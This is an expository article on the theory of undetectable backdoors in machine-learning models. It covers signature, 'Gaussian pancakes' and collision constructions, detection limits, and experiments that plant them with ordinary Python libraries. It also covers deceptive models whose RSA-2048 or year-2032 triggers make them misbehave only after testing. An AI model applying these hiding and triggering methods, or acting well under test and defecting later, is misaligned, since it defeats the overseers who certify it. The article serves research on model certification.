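Testing can support the test claim only if the tester can obtain new inputs and their correct labels. *Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2021) studies what happens when the tester can't. In one scenario, a pharmaceutical company runs a large study of drugs A and B for a disease that depends on many genes. The company releases a model that fits all the study data, and doctors use it to choose treatments. But the company has designed the model to make wrong choices for a particular group of future patients, to whom it hopes to sell its new drug C. Repeating the study would be prohibitively difficult.

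In the formal version, the tester knows the input distribution and can recognise a valid input, but cannot efficiently produce a new one. The trainer receives examples with yes-or-no labels and returns a program that labels all of them correctly. With probability one half, the program is right on every input from the distribution, and otherwise it is right on exactly half of the distribution. The trainer "strongly spoofs" the true labelling if no efficient algorithm, even given all the examples and the program's full code, can tell these two cases apart with accuracy above 2/3.

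This definition implies a weaker version of the inequality for certifiers. Let c be the probability of accepting a perfect program and s the probability of accepting a useless one. The two kinds of program are equally likely, so the certifier answers correctly with probability (c + 1 − s)/2. This is at most 2/3, so c ≤ s + 1/3.

Moitra and colleagues prove that strong spoofing is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation and unique signature schemes exist. In a unique signature scheme, every message has exactly one valid signature. In their construction, almost every valid input outside the training examples contains a signature that the tester has never seen, and the trainer obfuscates the program before releasing it. If the tester could distinguish two obfuscated programs that differ only on inputs with a particular unseen signature, someone could use the tester's method to recover that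 signature. They would build a program whose behaviour on those inputs depends on the signature's first bit, use the method to read that bit, and repeat this for each remaining bit. The signature scheme rules this out, so the tester cannot learn from the code how the program treats inputs with unfamiliar signatures.

A weaker result holds without any unproven assumption if the trainer has more computing time than the tester. The correct labels form a long string, and the first few bits of an input give the position of its label in that string. The trainer can compute the string, but a tester limited to a fixed polynomial running time cannot reliably distinguish it from random bits. The trainer keeps the labels at positions used by the training examples and replaces the rest with random bits. The tester cannot reliably detect the change because the original string already looked random.

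Both results also limit attempts to certify a model from its weights alone. Researchers have proposed formulas that bound a network's error on new data using a quantity computed from its weights, such as a product of norms of its weight matrices. Moitra and colleagues' theorems imply that no efficiently computable quantity controls this error for every model, at least under their cryptographic assumptions.

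New test cases quickly expose spoofing. A program that is right half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 new cases. The same 20 cases would not expose the signature backdoor, because the backdoored classifier does as well on new cases as the honest classifier.

### Triggers that need no attacker

A deployed model could also encounter its trigger without anyone intending harm. Hubinger credits the standard example to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Checking for them takes one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to set off the bad behaviour, and no factorisation was known when Hubinger wrote. He expects that somebody will probably publish one eventually, and a model that reads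 web pages could then come across it.

Until the factors are published, the failure rate from this trigger is practically zero on every distribution that anyone can sample. Afterwards, it equals the share of inputs that contain the factors. The rate changes even though the weights do not, so a certificate that makes the deployment claim has to state a time period as well as a distribution. Publishing the factors also lets anyone make triggered inputs, whereas publishing one triggered input for the signature backdoor would not help anyone make others.

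Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. For instance, a model could misbehave only on a text for which SHA-512, a standard function that condenses any input to 512 bits, returns all zeros. Cryptographers expect such a text to exist, but nobody has proved it. A tester who understands this model therefore cannot prove that some input makes it fail, whereas with RSA-2048 the tester can, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime.

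A trigger can also be something more ordinary, such as a date. *Low probability estimation* describes a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on a collection of newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might spot inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. No theorem guarantees that this trigger is hard to find, and a careful enough forgery might set it off, but 2032 will arrive even if every forgery fails.

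These thought experiments show that a model can pass its tests and still fail later, but they don't show how often trained models contain such triggers. Hubinger is concerned about deceptive models, which behave well during training so that they can pursue other aims later. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares deceptive models with planted backdoors and cautions that theorems about backdoors apply only as far as the analogy holds. One difference is that a malicious trainer can write a trigger directly into the model, while gradient descent adjusts weights according to their effect on training examples. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 would never succeed during training, so the behaviour behind it would never occur and gradient descent could not reinforce it.

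### Does a failure that nobody can trigger matter?

One might argue that a failure no tester can trigger is harmless, so a certificate can ignore it. All large models probably err on some inputs that no one will ever submit, and people use them anyway.

The argument is sound if Snoogle has deleted every copy of the signing key. As long as the signature scheme remains secure, h′ agrees with h on every input that anyone will realistically produce, and the bank is no worse off using h′ than h. But the bank cannot tell from the model whether the key is gone, because the weights are the same whether Snoogle deleted it, kept it or sold it. And if someone later breaks the signature scheme, anyone with the verification key could make triggered inputs, even if Snoogle did delete the signing key.

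If the key still exists, the premise that no test finds the trigger is false, because the theorem covers only testers without the key. Anyone who holds the key can trigger the failure as fast as a computer can sign a message. With ordinary failures, testers and users search under similar conditions, so a long search that finds nothing is some evidence that users won't find a failure either. The Alignment Research Center notes that this evidence is weaker when users search deliberately and with more resources than the testers had. With the signature backdoor, a tester without the key would have to break the signature scheme to trigger the failure, while the key holder only has to compute one signature.

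The bound from ten million clean tests can be far too low even if Snoogle is probably honest. Suppose the bank puts the probability of a backdoor at one in a hundred and expects that a backdoor would affect one application in a thousand. The expected failure rate from the backdoor alone is then one in a hundred thousand, more than 30 times the bound. By Bayes' rule, passing a test multiplies the odds of a backdoor by s/c, which is practically 1 for an undetectable backdoor and a test that honest models usually pass. So after ten million clean tests, the bank should still put the probability of a backdoor at one in a hundred.

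## Does reading the weights reveal the trigger?

An inspector who reads the code of the signature backdoor finds a verification block that honest training would not produce. Goldwasser and colleagues also built two backdoors that add nothing to the network. In both, Snoogle uses the architecture, training algorithm and data that the bank gave it, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient tester can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with every weight and all the training data.

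### Learning with random cosines

The main construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method trains a network with one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates, the hidden layer computes m numbers called features:

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

Here g_i is a list of d weights, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The inner product g_i·x is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by its weight. The number b_i is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and shifts the wave. Training never changes g_i or b_i. It only chooses output weights w_1, …, w_m, and the classifier returns the sign of the total

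S(x) = w_1·φ_1(x) + … + w_m·φ_m(x)

Each feature is a wave across the input space in a random direction, and a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate complicated functions. Choosing the output weights is then a linear classification problem, which computers solve quickly. With enough features, the method performs about as well as a much slower technique that classifies each input by its similarity to the training examples.

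Snoogle draws the hidden-layer weights, but the method seems to leave it little other room to cheat. The bank can fix the number of features, the data and the procedure for choosing output weights, and it could even demand a proof that Snoogle followed these instructions.

### Gaussian pancakes

The backdoor relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. Someone picks a secret direction s, a vector of length 1 in a space of k dimensions, and hands out pairs (y, z). Each y is a list of k standard normal numbers, and each z lies between 0 and 1. Either every z is random and unrelated to y, or every z follows the rule

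z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

where γ is a fixed number of at least 2√k, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means that only the fractional part is kept. The problem is to tell which of these two cases produced the pairs.

The next step keeps only the pairs whose z is very close to 1/2, then discards z. If z was unrelated to y, the remaining vectors are still ordinary Gaussian vectors. If z followed the rule, γ(y·s) is close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5 for every remaining vector. These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, 1/γ apart and perpendicular to s, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Snoogle uses the vector ω = γs, whose inner product with each of them is close to a half-integer, as the backdoor key.

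To keep the key small, Snoogle hides the pancakes in a few coordinates. It picks k of the d input coordinates at random, fills those positions of each g_i with a pancake vector, and fills the rest with draws from an ordinary normal distribution. The key is zero outside the k chosen positions, so its inner product with the full g_i equals its inner product with the pancake vector inside g_i.

### How the key flips every feature

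To trigger the backdoor, Activate adds the key to the input: x′ = x + ω.

Suppose that one feature has g·ω = 3.5 and that g·x + b is 0.1 for the original input. The feature is the cosine of a tenth of a full turn, or 36 degrees, which is about 0.81. Adding the key raises 0.1 to 3.6. The three whole turns make no difference, and the remaining 0.6 of a turn is 216 degrees, whose cosine is about −0.81. The feature has kept its size and changed its sign. The same happens for any half-integer j + 1/2:

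cos(2π(g·x + b + j + 1/2)) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

The half-integer differs from feature to feature, but every feature changes sign, so the total S(x) becomes −S(x) and the classification flips. This works for any output weights, so Snoogle can train them honestly. The network contains no component that checks for the key or switches the output. Adding the key a second time flips the classification back, because twice a half-integer is a whole number.

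In practice the inner products are only close to half-integers. If the one above were 3.51, the feature would change from 0.81 to −0.77. Such small errors could decide the outcome when S(x) is close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that, when the output weights are scaled to length 1, the absolute value of S(x) exceeds a margin of one over some polynomial in m for every valid input. If each inner product is within d^(−r) of a half-integer, the errors change the total by at most roughly √m / d^r. Snoogle can choose any constant r, so it can make this change smaller than the margin. If only some inputs meet the assumption, the backdoor still works on those. For inputs very near the decision boundary, standard methods of finding adversarial examples would work instead.

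### What the theorem guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every data distribution and every constant whole number c, there is a backdoor of this kind that

- changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates of the input
- moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 2·d^(1/(2c))
- is undetectable to efficient testers with white-box access, if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers

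For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, c = 2 gives a key that changes 388 values and has a length of about 39, while c = 3 gives one that changes 53 values and has a length of about 15. The smaller key offers less protection, because the secret direction lies in a space of 53 dimensions instead of 388 and the corresponding lattice problem is smaller too. The theorem covers what happens as d grows, so it does not establish which sizes are secure.

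An altered coordinate typically changes by about 2, whatever the value of c. Nobody would see this change on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it would push the colour value out of range.

The proof of undetectability shows how to use a successful tester to recognise pancakes. To find out whether m vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors or pancakes, someone can use them as hidden-layer weights, draw the numbers b_i, train the output weights honestly and give the network to the tester. This procedure is exactly the honest training algorithm if the vectors are ordinary, and exactly Snoogle's if they are pancakes. The tester's output therefore distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage as it distinguishes the two kinds of networks.

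An efficient way to recognise pancakes would in turn give an efficient way to solve problems about lattices. A lattice is the grid of points obtained by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. In hundreds of dimensions, it can be very hard to find the shortest steps between grid points when the given basis vectors are long. The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers to solve efficiently. The first is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice is below a given length or exceeds it by at least some polynomial factor. The second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are within a polynomial factor of being as short as possible.

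Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for these problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on problems of this kind being hard, so a general method of finding this backdoor would also be a breakthrough against that cryptography.

The bank would learn nothing new by asking Snoogle to disclose its random numbers, because they are the hidden-layer weights, which the bank already has. Snoogle could correctly prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data and still have planted the backdoor, unless the proof also covered how it drew those numbers. The limit on efficient certifiers therefore applies here even if they read every weight.

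### Why spectral detectors fail

Spectral detectors look for a direction in which data are unusually spread out. Pancakes have a secret direction, but the spread along it is not unusual, because slicing a bell curve into many thin, evenly spaced layers hardly changes its variance. With k = 100 and γ = 20, for instance, the layers are 0.05 apart, and the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than 10^(−3,000), which is too small to detect with any realistic number of features.

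The layers would be obvious to anyone who looked along the secret direction. Looking along a direction three degrees away hides them, because it blurs each layer by about 0.05, which is as much as the distance between layers. Even if a tester already knows which 100 coordinates carry the key, a random direction in those 100 dimensions has a probability below 10^(−120) of falling within three degrees of the secret one.

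These figures rule out only measuring variances and guessing directions. The lattice reduction covers cleverer methods. Goldwasser and colleagues add that, before anyone had connected CLWE to lattices, researchers had shown that methods based only on statistical averages need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems. A tester with unlimited time could find the backdoor by trying every direction, so it is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

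### A backdoor in random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network whose hidden layer uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The honest algorithm draws each g_i from the standard normal distribution, computes the features ReLU(g_i·x), and outputs +1 if their average exceeds a threshold τ that it sets using the data.

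Snoogle picks a secret vector ν of length 1 that is zero in most coordinates. It draws each g_i with variance 1 in every direction except along ν, where the variance is 1 + θ. To trigger the backdoor, it adds λν to the input, with λ greater than 1/θ. This makes the numbers entering the ReLU functions vary more widely. The average of ReLU(Z) for a normal variable Z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so the wider spread raises the average feature above the threshold. The backdoor can only change the output from −1 to +1, which is enough for Snoogle's customers because they want refusals turned into approvals.

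To detect the backdoor, a tester has to notice a little extra variance along a sparse unknown direction, a problem statisticians call sparse principal component analysis. Unlike the pancakes, the weights do vary more along the secret direction, so θ has to be small enough for chance variation among a limited number of features to hide the difference.

The hardness assumption, the planted clique conjecture, comes from graph theory. It concerns a network of n points in which each pair is linked with probability one half. The conjecture states that no efficient algorithm can tell whether all the points in a secret group have then been linked to each other, if the group is much smaller than √n. Goldwasser and colleagues give only a proof sketch for this construction and say they did not try to optimise it. The construction shows that the approach does not depend on cosines or lattices. In general,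 the trainer needs a distribution that looks like the honest one and has a secret that controls the features.

### Building the backdoor in ordinary code

The 2022 paper gave algorithms and proofs but no program. To find out whether the attack requires specialised cryptographic software, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version. They needed only numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for numerical computing.

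The difficult part was drawing the pancake vectors. The default program from Collins and colleagues uses a simple substitute for the distribution in the theorem. It draws an ordinary Gaussian vector, adds a small error to its inner product with the key, and keeps the vector only if the result falls within a fixed tolerance of a half-integer. The true distribution gives vectors less weight the further they are from a layer, with no sharp cut-off. The substitute also kept only about one vector in five at the settings they tested. They therefore derived an exact method, which first picks a layer and then a position near it, and discards nothing.

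In the main experiment, inputs had 64 coordinates, the key used 10 of them, and the network had 1,200 features. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the backdoored network's classifications, whereas the theorem guarantees that all of them flip.

Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the tolerance, which their program had set at 0.1. This allowed an error of up to a tenth of a turn in each feature. With 10 key coordinates in place of d, the bound √m / d^r on the total error was √1,200 / 10, or about 3.5, which is far too large to guarantee a flip. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 reduced the bound to about 0.035 and raised the flip rate to 99.8% with the substitute and 99.9% with the exact method.

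They then ran six comparisons between backdoored and clean networks. Two checked whether the hidden-layer weights follow a normal distribution, and a third checked whether their spread was unusually large in any direction. The other three compared the networks' scores, their share of positive answers and the shape of their confidence margins on ordinary inputs. None showed a significant difference. The results were similar across ten settings with up to 128 input coordinates, where the key took up between 8% and 50% of the coordinates.

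Passing these tests is weak evidence of undetectability. The checks on single weights and on spread would miss the backdoor even if some other efficient test could find it, because each weight on its own is almost exactly normal and the spread along the secret direction is almost exactly 1. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean networks to check whether their tests were sensitive enough, and again found no significant difference. That comparison can show that the tests rarely raise false alarms, but showing that they would catch a backdoor requires running them on networks with a known flaw.

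The sizes are another limitation. Collins and colleagues chose them for convenience, and they caution that nothing in their results shows these sizes to be cryptographically meaningful. The theorem does not establish that finding a key confined to 10 coordinates is hard. They also did not try a tester who chooses queries based on earlier answers. Their results do show that the backdoor works as the theory predicts and that planting it takes only ordinary programming skill.

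### How far the result reaches

Both white-box constructions have a single hidden layer, and training does not change the weights Snoogle sampled for it. Most neural networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights can survive further training.

The key also leaks easily. Snoogle adds the same vector, the key, to every input, so a customer can recover it by subtracting the original application from the edited one, and can then sell the service too. With the signature backdoor, a customer who buys one edited application cannot make another. Anyone with the key can also prove that Snoogle cheated by showing that the key's inner product with almost every g_i is a half-integer. The chance of this happening in an honest network with a thousand features is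 practically zero. Collins and colleagues point out that if the bank keeps its applications on file, the same difference may turn up between otherwise unrelated inputs and reveal a backdoor hidden in the weights.

A more serious criticism is that the key to the lattice-based construction gives its holder no extra power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, measures a backdoor by its strength, which compares the adversarial examples that the key provides with the best ones that someone without the key can find efficiently. The key gives an advantage only if the strength is above 1. The paper reports that the strength is below 1 for this construction, which means an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key holder gets. It credits this point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

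A short calculation shows one way this can happen. The cosine features change very quickly as the input moves. If someone shifts an input by a vector of length L, chosen without regard to the weights, the average correlation between the old and new features is

e^(−2π²L²)

For L = 0.5 this is less than 1%. The new total is then almost unrelated to the old one, so the classification typically flips about half the time. An outsider who can query the model therefore needs about two random shifts to flip an input. A key that occupies k coordinates has length 2√k, or about 6.3 for k = 10, so the outsider's shift is less than a tenth as long as the key.

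The experiments by Collins and colleagues fit this explanation. When they added a random vector of the same kind as the key, 48.9% of classifications flipped. They took this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the right key. It also means that a wrong key works on about half of inputs.

The ReLU construction has a similar weakness. In an honest ReLU network, the average feature is close to the length of the input divided by √(2π), so lengthening the input in any direction raises it. With θ = 0.5, λ = 3 and an input of length 1, the key holder multiplies the average feature by about 3.8. Someone without the key who adds a vector of length λ at right angles to the input multiplies it by about 3.2.

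This weakens the backdoors as an obstacle to certifying robustness, though it doesn't make them easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues' argument about robustness is most damaging when honest training produces robust networks, because a certifier then cannot safely certify them even though they are robust. They cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers may resist adversarial attacks better than others. But if an honest cosine network already has failing inputs closer than the key's length, the robustness claim at that distance is false with or without a backdoor, and a certifier should reject both the honest and the backdoored network. The key holder still has a reliable attack, because the key flips the classification of nearly every input at the first attempt, without any queries to the model.

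## Could a tester with unlimited computing power find it?

A tester with unlimited time can find the cosine backdoor, because honest networks practically never contain a direction that flips every feature. To escape such a search, a backdoor must exploit something that honest networks contain too. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, ICML 2026) describes such a backdoor. Almost every honest network of a certain design has pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. A malicious trainer can choose the weights so that they know some of these pairs.

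### Collisions instead of flips

This backdoor changes an input while keeping the output almost the same, whereas the backdoors described so far change an input slightly to get a different output. The original and changed inputs are called a collision. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describes the two goals as, in a sense, duals, and gives a version of the cosine backdoor that produces collisions. If the key's inner product with every weight vector is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer, adding the key leaves every cosine almost unchanged.

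Collisions matter most for networks that produce embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or text, and inputs with close embeddings count as similar. In an image-matching system, the key holder could cover a picture with a strong noise-like pattern and still have it match the original. But the key holder can't choose both pictures freely, because the second is always the first plus a multiple of the key. A collision is an error only if the two inputs should have had different outputs. In a loan classifier that answers only yes or no, for example, any two approved applicants collide because they get the same output.

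### Three conditions on the network

Let n be the number of input coordinates and m the number of values that the first layer computes. The construction requires the following:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The rest of the network, g, neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. For some positive constants a and b, a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖ for all u and v.
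- Every input coordinate is a whole number between −B and B, where B is at most polynomial in n.

The first layer maps inputs into fewer dimensions, which forces some of them close together. These collisions persist in the output because there is an upper limit on how much the later layers can stretch distances. There is also a lower limit, which prevents the later layers from creating new collisions that an outsider could find more easily.

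Training can adjust the later layers as long as they stay within these limits. Ordinary ReLU violates them because it turns all negative numbers into zero. The construction uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, often 0.01. The later layers also cannot reduce the number of dimensions. This excludes most classifiers, whose last layer usually outputs only one number per class.

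The third condition is needed because collisions are easy to find without it. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a matrix A with more columns than rows always has a nonzero vector x for which Ax = 0, and anyone can find one by solving linear equations. If inputs can be arbitrary fractions, the solver can shrink x to any size. If they can be arbitrarily large whole numbers, the solver can scale x up until rounding its entries to whole numbers hardly matters. The problem is hard only when inputs are bounded whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

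### Planting the key

Snoogle's key is a list z of n random signs, each +1 or −1. It wants every row r of the matrix to satisfy

|r·z| ≤ κ√n

where κ is a constant times 2^(−n/m). For an ordinary Gaussian row, r·z is typically about √n in size. Redrawing each row until the product happened to be small enough would take around 2^(n/m) attempts, so the sampler works backwards. It first draws an allowed value t for the product, then draws the row from the Gaussian distribution restricted to rows with r·z = t. One way to do this is to draw an ordinary Gaussian row g and correct it:

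r = g − ((g·z − t)/n)·z

For a row of four weights with z = (1, −1, −1, 1), g = (0.9, −0.3, 1.2, 0.4) and t = 0, the product g·z is 0.4, so the sampler subtracts 0.1 times z and gets (0.8, −0.2, 1.3, 0.3), whose product with z is zero. With 10,000 weights in a row, the typical correction to each weight is only about 0.01, while the weights are about 1 in size.

For any input x, Activate triggers the backdoor by returning x′ = x + z. The first layer then computes Ax′ = Ax + Az, which is almost equal to Ax, so the later layers produce almost the same output. Adding a larger whole-number multiple of z makes the change to the input more visible but still barely affects the output.

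### Why the weights look Gaussian

For a fixed z, each row has a normal distribution except along z. Because z is random and hidden, the relevant distribution is that of A over all possible keys. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors that would satisfy the condition for every row of A. The sampler is equally likely to produce A from each of these vectors, so its density is the honest Gaussian density multiplied by N(A) and a constant. If N(A) were the same for every matrix, the backdoored and honest distributions would be identical.

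The average of N(A) over honest matrices is

2^n · q^m

where q is the probability that a standard normal number lies within κ of zero. If Snoogle sets κ so that q = 2 · 2^(−n/m), the average is 2^m. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, an honest matrix therefore has on average 2^100 suitable vectors among the 2^10,000 possible ones.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that N(A) is rarely far from this average. Two random sign vectors are almost at right angles, so whether one is suitable depends very little on whether the other is. They show that the average of N(A)² exceeds the square of the average of N(A) by only a small fraction, of order (m/n)·log(n/m) when m is large. Most of the remaining variation comes from pairs of vectors that are nearly at right angles, because there are enormous numbers of these pairs, even though the correlation within each is tiny.

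### What an unlimited tester gains

The two distributions differ slightly, and a tester can detect part of the difference by adding up the squares of all the weights. The sampler nearly eliminates each row's component along z, so each row contributes about 1 less to the expected total. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the expected total is 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and 999,900 for a backdoored one. The total has a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the best cut-off gives the tester an advantage of about 0.03.

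In general, this test has an advantage of order √(m/n), or 0.1 here, ignoring constant factors. The paper proves that even a tester with unlimited computing time can improve on this by at most a logarithmic factor. If the total variation distance is 0.1, a certifier that accepts 99% of honest models must accept at least 89% of backdoored ones, however long it computes.

An advantage of order √(m/n) is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as a power of n. This backdoor is therefore detectable even by efficient testers under the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues used in 2022. It limits all testers to a small advantage, even those with unlimited computing power. The cosine backdoor limits testers to a negligible advantage, but only if they are efficient.

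The difference could matter to a customer who buys many models. A bank that received about 2,200 independently drawn first layers of this size, either all honest or all backdoored, could add up the squared weights to tell which, with a 5% chance of error in either case. With a single model, the test is hardly better than guessing.

### Why outsiders cannot find a collision

With only one row, finding a suitable z means dividing n numbers into two groups whose totals are almost equal. The 2^n possible divisions include many good ones, but known efficient methods find only much worse ones. With more rows, the same division has to balance every row.

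For n = 10,000 and m = 100, a random sign vector gives row products of about 100. The best known efficient algorithms reduce them to about 10, ignoring constants. Snoogle's key gives products of about 10^(−28).

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, connect this gap to lattice problems. Suppose someone has an efficient method for finding good sign vectors. They could use it to find short vectors in any lattice, roughly as follows:

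1. Scatter many random points over a wide region and record each point's position within the lattice cell it lands in. If the region is wide enough, these positions are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice.
2. Write the positions as the columns of a matrix, and use the method to find signs that make their signed sum almost zero.
3. Take the same signed sum of the original points. Each point is a lattice vector plus its position in the cell, so the sum lies very close to a lattice vector.

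This lattice vector is shorter than the starting basis vectors, because the random points were not too far from the origin and the leftover error is small. Repeating the procedure gives shorter and shorter vectors. The full proof also handles the difference between uniform and Gaussian entries.

The backdoor relies on a version of this result that allows any whole-number entries up to B. If standard lattice problems are hard and n is at most polynomial in m, no efficient algorithm finds a nonzero vector whose product with every row is below 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε above zero. In the example, this threshold is a little below 1 and efficient algorithms reach about 10, so the lattice proof does not cover the range between them. Bogdanov and colleagues give separate evidence that a family of algorithms, including ones that process the matrix one column at a time, fails in most of this range.

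These results concern honest matrices, but the bank receives a backdoored one. If the distributions of honest and backdoored matrices were at a total variation distance of 0.1, a method could still find collisions in 5% of backdoored matrices and in no honest ones. The proof therefore uses a stricter measure, Rényi divergence, to show that a method that succeeds with probability p on backdoored matrices succeeds with probability at least roughly p² on honest ones. A method that worked on one backdoored matrix in a thousand would work on at least about one honest matrix in a million, which is still far from negligible.

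### How strong is the backdoor?

Strength for collisions is the ratio δ_1/δ_0 of two distances between outputs. For every input, someone with the key can find a different input whose output is at most δ_0 away. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs whose outputs are at most δ_1 apart, except with negligible probability, even if it has all the weights. The ratio again has to exceed 1 for the key to give an advantage.

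The paper's main theorem, Theorem 7, covers a network with d layers in which the first meets the conditions above. Let α be the slope of the leaky ReLU. For each later weight matrix, divide the most that it stretches any vector by the least, and let γ be an upper limit on this ratio. If m grows at least as fast as some power of n but more slowly than n, the strength is at least a constant times

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2 + ε) · γ^(d−1))

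With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the factor 2^(n/m) is 2^100, or about 10^30. Dividing by √n and √m leaves about 10^27, ignoring constants and ε. With a slope of 0.01, each layer divides the strength by another 100, even if γ = 1. That leaves about 10^7 at ten layers and no guarantee at fourteen. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, says there is no hard constraint on depth, which is true when n can grow with the number of layers.

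The theorem also assumes that the weights have enough digits. A row product of 10^(−28) requires weights accurate to about 30 decimal places. If Snoogle stored them as ordinary 32-bit numbers and rounded each one in the usual way, the product would be a few millionths. The key would still give far better collisions than outsiders are known to find, but its strength would be nowhere near 2^100.

### The experiments

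Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The network's frozen first layer reduces each picture's 784 pixels to 256 values, and later layers produce an embedding. A linear classifier using the embedding reached about 89% accuracy on the test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. To make the change visible, they added a scaled-up copy of the key. This could push black or white pixels out of range, so they first made the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. Depending on the settings, the embeddings of colliding pictures could be orders of magnitude closer together than those of other pictures in the same category.

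The theorem does not guarantee a useful backdoor at this size. Here 2^(n/m) is about 8, while √n · √m is 448, so the bound on the strength is well below 1 unless the unstated constant is large. The paper leaves the exact total variation distance for specific sizes to future work.

A second experiment tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single layer with n = 100. The table gives the length of Az in the paper's units, so smaller numbers mean better collisions. The first method picks the shortest column of A. The second goes through the columns in random order and chooses each entry of z to keep the running total short. The third finds a vector z for which Az is exactly zero, then rounds its entries to +1 or −1. For the second and third methods, the table gives the best of 100 runs.

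| Rows m | With the key | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounded solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best method's result was 200 million to 400 million times longer than the key's, and the paper puts the strength at roughly 10^9. The search allowed only the entries −1, 0 and 1, but the paper predicts that a larger range would help outsiders by at most a factor of B.

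They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. LLL can recover the key if κ is small enough that the key stands out from every other whole-number vector. In tests with n up to 50 and n/m = 10/3, it failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). They expect rounding errors to make it fail for larger n. A standard test of normality also found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix.

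These experiments do not test resistance to unlimited computing power. With κ at about 10^(−10) and ten rows, an honest matrix has on average fewer than 10^(−70) suitable sign vectors. A tester who could try all 2^100 sign vectors would therefore find the key and know that someone had planted it. The paper acknowledges that backdoored and honest models are no longer statistically close when κ is this small. It suggests that plausibly no efficient test can distinguish them, but leaves the question open.

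### What the trainer knows

When κ is large enough for the theorem to apply, a bank with unlimited time could list every suitable sign vector and find all the resulting collisions. But almost every honest model has about as many, so finding them would not show that Snoogle had planted a key. If Snoogle did plant one, every vector on the list is equally likely to be the key, and in the example the list has about 2^100 vectors.

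A certificate that the model has no close collisions would therefore be false for both honest and backdoored models. The bank needs to know whether anyone can produce these collisions on demand, and that depends on what Snoogle knows. Two trainers could deliver the same weights even if one drew them honestly and the other planted a key. Only the second could produce the collisions, and the bank could not determine from the weights which trainer it was dealing with. At best, the weights would make one slightly more likely than the other, as the sum of squares does. For stronger assurance, the bank would need evidence of how Snoogle drew the random numbers.

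The same asymmetry has a benign use, which is proving who trained a model. A trainer could plant a key in its own model and later show that it knows a collision nobody else could have found. Publishing the collision would reveal the key, since the two inputs differ by z, but the trainer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows the collision without revealing it. A thief could still weaken the evidence by adding noise to the first layer. With 10,000 inputs, random changes of about 0.1 to each weight would raise the key's row products to about 10, which outsiders can match, though the noise would also alter the model's outputs.

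## Have such backdoors been built in deep networks and language models?

Researchers have planted cryptographic backdoors in working image classifiers and written cryptographic circuits into language models. But nobody has proved that a backdoor in an ordinarily trained deep network is undetectable to a tester who has the weights.

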